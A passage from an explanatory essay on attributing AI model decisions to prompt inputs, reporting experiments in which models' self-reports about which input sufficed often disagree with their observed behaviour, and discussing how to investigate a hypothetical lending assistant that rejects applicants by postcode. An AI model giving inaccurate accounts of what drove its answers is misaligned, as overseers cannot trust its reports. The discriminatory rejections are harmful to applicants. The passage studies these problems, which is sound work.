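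The formula and the graph contain the same information, and so do the table and the drawing. In the driving task, one set of cameras usually contains the view that annotators marked as supporting the answer.

In one experiment, each model received two inputs, answered the question, and stated what it would have answered with each input alone. Javadov and colleagues then ran the model with each input alone. An input counted as sufficient if it led to the same answer as both together. Because there were only two inputs, removing one left only the other, so these runs also show which inputs were necessary. The table combines the results for all ten models.

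| Task | Either enough: reported | Either enough: observed | Neither enough: reported | Neither enough: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 28.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Function symmetry | 92.6% | 80.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Network flow | 88.3% | 54.6% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| Driving scenes | 41.3% | 59.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

In the first three tasks, models reported too often that either input alone was enough. This overreporting was greatest for network flow, where the models often gave different answers to the table and the drawing even though both describe the same network. In the driving task, models instead often credited a single set of cameras when either set alone would have led to the same answer. In all four tasks, they underreported cases where neither input alone was enough.

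These percentages compare totals, so they could hide errors that cancel out. For two small Gemma models, Javadov and colleagues also compared reports with behaviour case by case. Median agreement across the four tasks was 41.9 per cent without extended reasoning and 44.5 per cent with it. False reports that an input was enough were about three to four times as common as false reports that it was not.

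A second experiment gave the models only one input, asked what they would answer if they also had the other, and then supplied it. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and starting input, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. For film genres, the median model predicted a change in 9.6 per cent of cases, but its answer changed in 70.1 per cent. For network flow, the figures were 0 and 34.4 per cent.

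The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. For two of the larger open-weight models, removing that instruction raised the median predicted change for film genres from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent, still well below the observed 68.8 per cent. Four alternative wordings reduced the gap in some cases but rarely closed it.

The film results also reflect unstable answers. Just switching between a prompt that asked for a self-report and a plain prompt changed the open-weight models' genre lists in more than half of cases, partly because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. When both answers came from the plain prompt, supplying the missing input still changed 60.6 per cent of them, but some of those changes could come from the same instability. The tasks with single answers are better evidence, since changing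 the prompt altered only about 4 per cent of answers in the function task.

Models also had to state directly whether the single input was sufficient. For film genres, when they called it insufficient, their answer later changed in a median of 77.6 per cent of cases. That rate is only slightly better than chance, because most film answers changed anyway, although Javadov and colleagues describe such claims as precise. The models also called the input insufficient in only 13.9 per cent of the cases in which the answer changed.

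In the driving task, when a report credited only one set of cameras, that set contained the annotated view in 97.3 per cent of cases. The corresponding figure for attributions based on behaviour was 86.9 per cent. The reports may therefore reflect the model's ability to recognise where the relevant evidence is. A model may be good at this and still be wrong about how its own answer would change without that evidence.

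These experiments involve whole images and texts, so the error rates may not carry over to two passages in a prompt. But the experiments are a good reason to check a model's statement that "the system instruction alone was enough" before accepting it. The check takes a single run when the model's answers are stable. Without it, the self-report shows only that the model gave that explanation.

### Investigating harmful or biased behaviour

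Suppose a lender's assistant rejects applicants from a certain postcode. One team wrote an instruction to treat the postcode as high risk, and another supplied worked examples in which the assistant rejects people from there. Either text alone is enough to cause the rejections. Each team deletes its own text, sees no change, and reports that its text was not responsible. Each team has shown only that its text was unnecessary while the other team's was present.

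An investigator should instead run the four-condition test on the two texts. The same test applies to the two possible motives in the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments and to names and colleges in hiring decisions.

Deleting a real cause may not stop the behaviour. If the lender removes only the instruction, the worked examples still lead the assistant to reject the applicants. The investigators might then wrongly conclude that the instruction never mattered and put it back. A remedy has to remove every member of at least one flip set.

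The smallest flip set is not always the best remedy. In the refund example, deleting the order record reverses the refusal with a single change, but the assistant could no longer recognise late orders. If the 30-day rule is the mistake, the shop should correct both statements of it. In the lending example, removing the postcode might be a good remedy if the assistant doesn't need it for anything else, though the rest of the address could still reveal where the applicant lives. After any change, investigators should rerun the prompt, because another source may still be enough to produce the same decision.

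Removing one sufficient cause can still help in prompts where the other is absent. Suppose that 70 per cent of the lender's prompts for these applicants contain both the instruction and the worked examples, and 30 per cent contain only the instruction. Deleting the instruction would stop the rejections in the second group, but an audit that sampled only the first would find no benefit. Investigators therefore need to know how often the causes occur together in use, as well as what happens in the case that prompted the complaint.

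Finding that each text was enough does not settle who is at fault. One team may have written its examples before the lender prohibited using postcodes, while the other may have ignored the prohibition. Those facts matter for blame but don't change which texts were enough. A team also cannot avoid all responsibility by pointing out that another team's text would have produced the same result.

### When it is reasonable to name one input

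Sometimes the shop can correctly name a single input. It can state that the assistant would not have refused without the order record, C, because C belongs to every minimal sufficient set. It should not call C the only cause, since the refusal also needed a rule. If internal tests show that the assistant took the rule from A and did not use B, the shop can also name A as the source of the rule.

When several passages state the same fact, the simplest accurate explanation is often the fact itself. Citing "the 30-day rule" covers A and B without suggesting that either was necessary. This works only for copies, so in the variant where the late order was also a sale item, the explanation has to mention both rules.

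People also choose among causes according to what they want to change. Halpern gives the example of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car accident. A road engineer might focus on a sharp bend, a politician on the legal drinking age, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Norms also affect the choice. When a seat belt breaks in a crash, a court is more likely to call it a cause if the belt failed to meet the legal standard.

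Similarly, suppose the shop has extended its refund window to 60 days but forgotten to update A and B. Staff looking for the error can leave out the order record, which is accurate. They cannot name A alone, because B contains the same error. The employee who maintains the system instructions may still report A as the mistake in that part of the prompt, as long as they add that correcting A alone might not have prevented the refusal.
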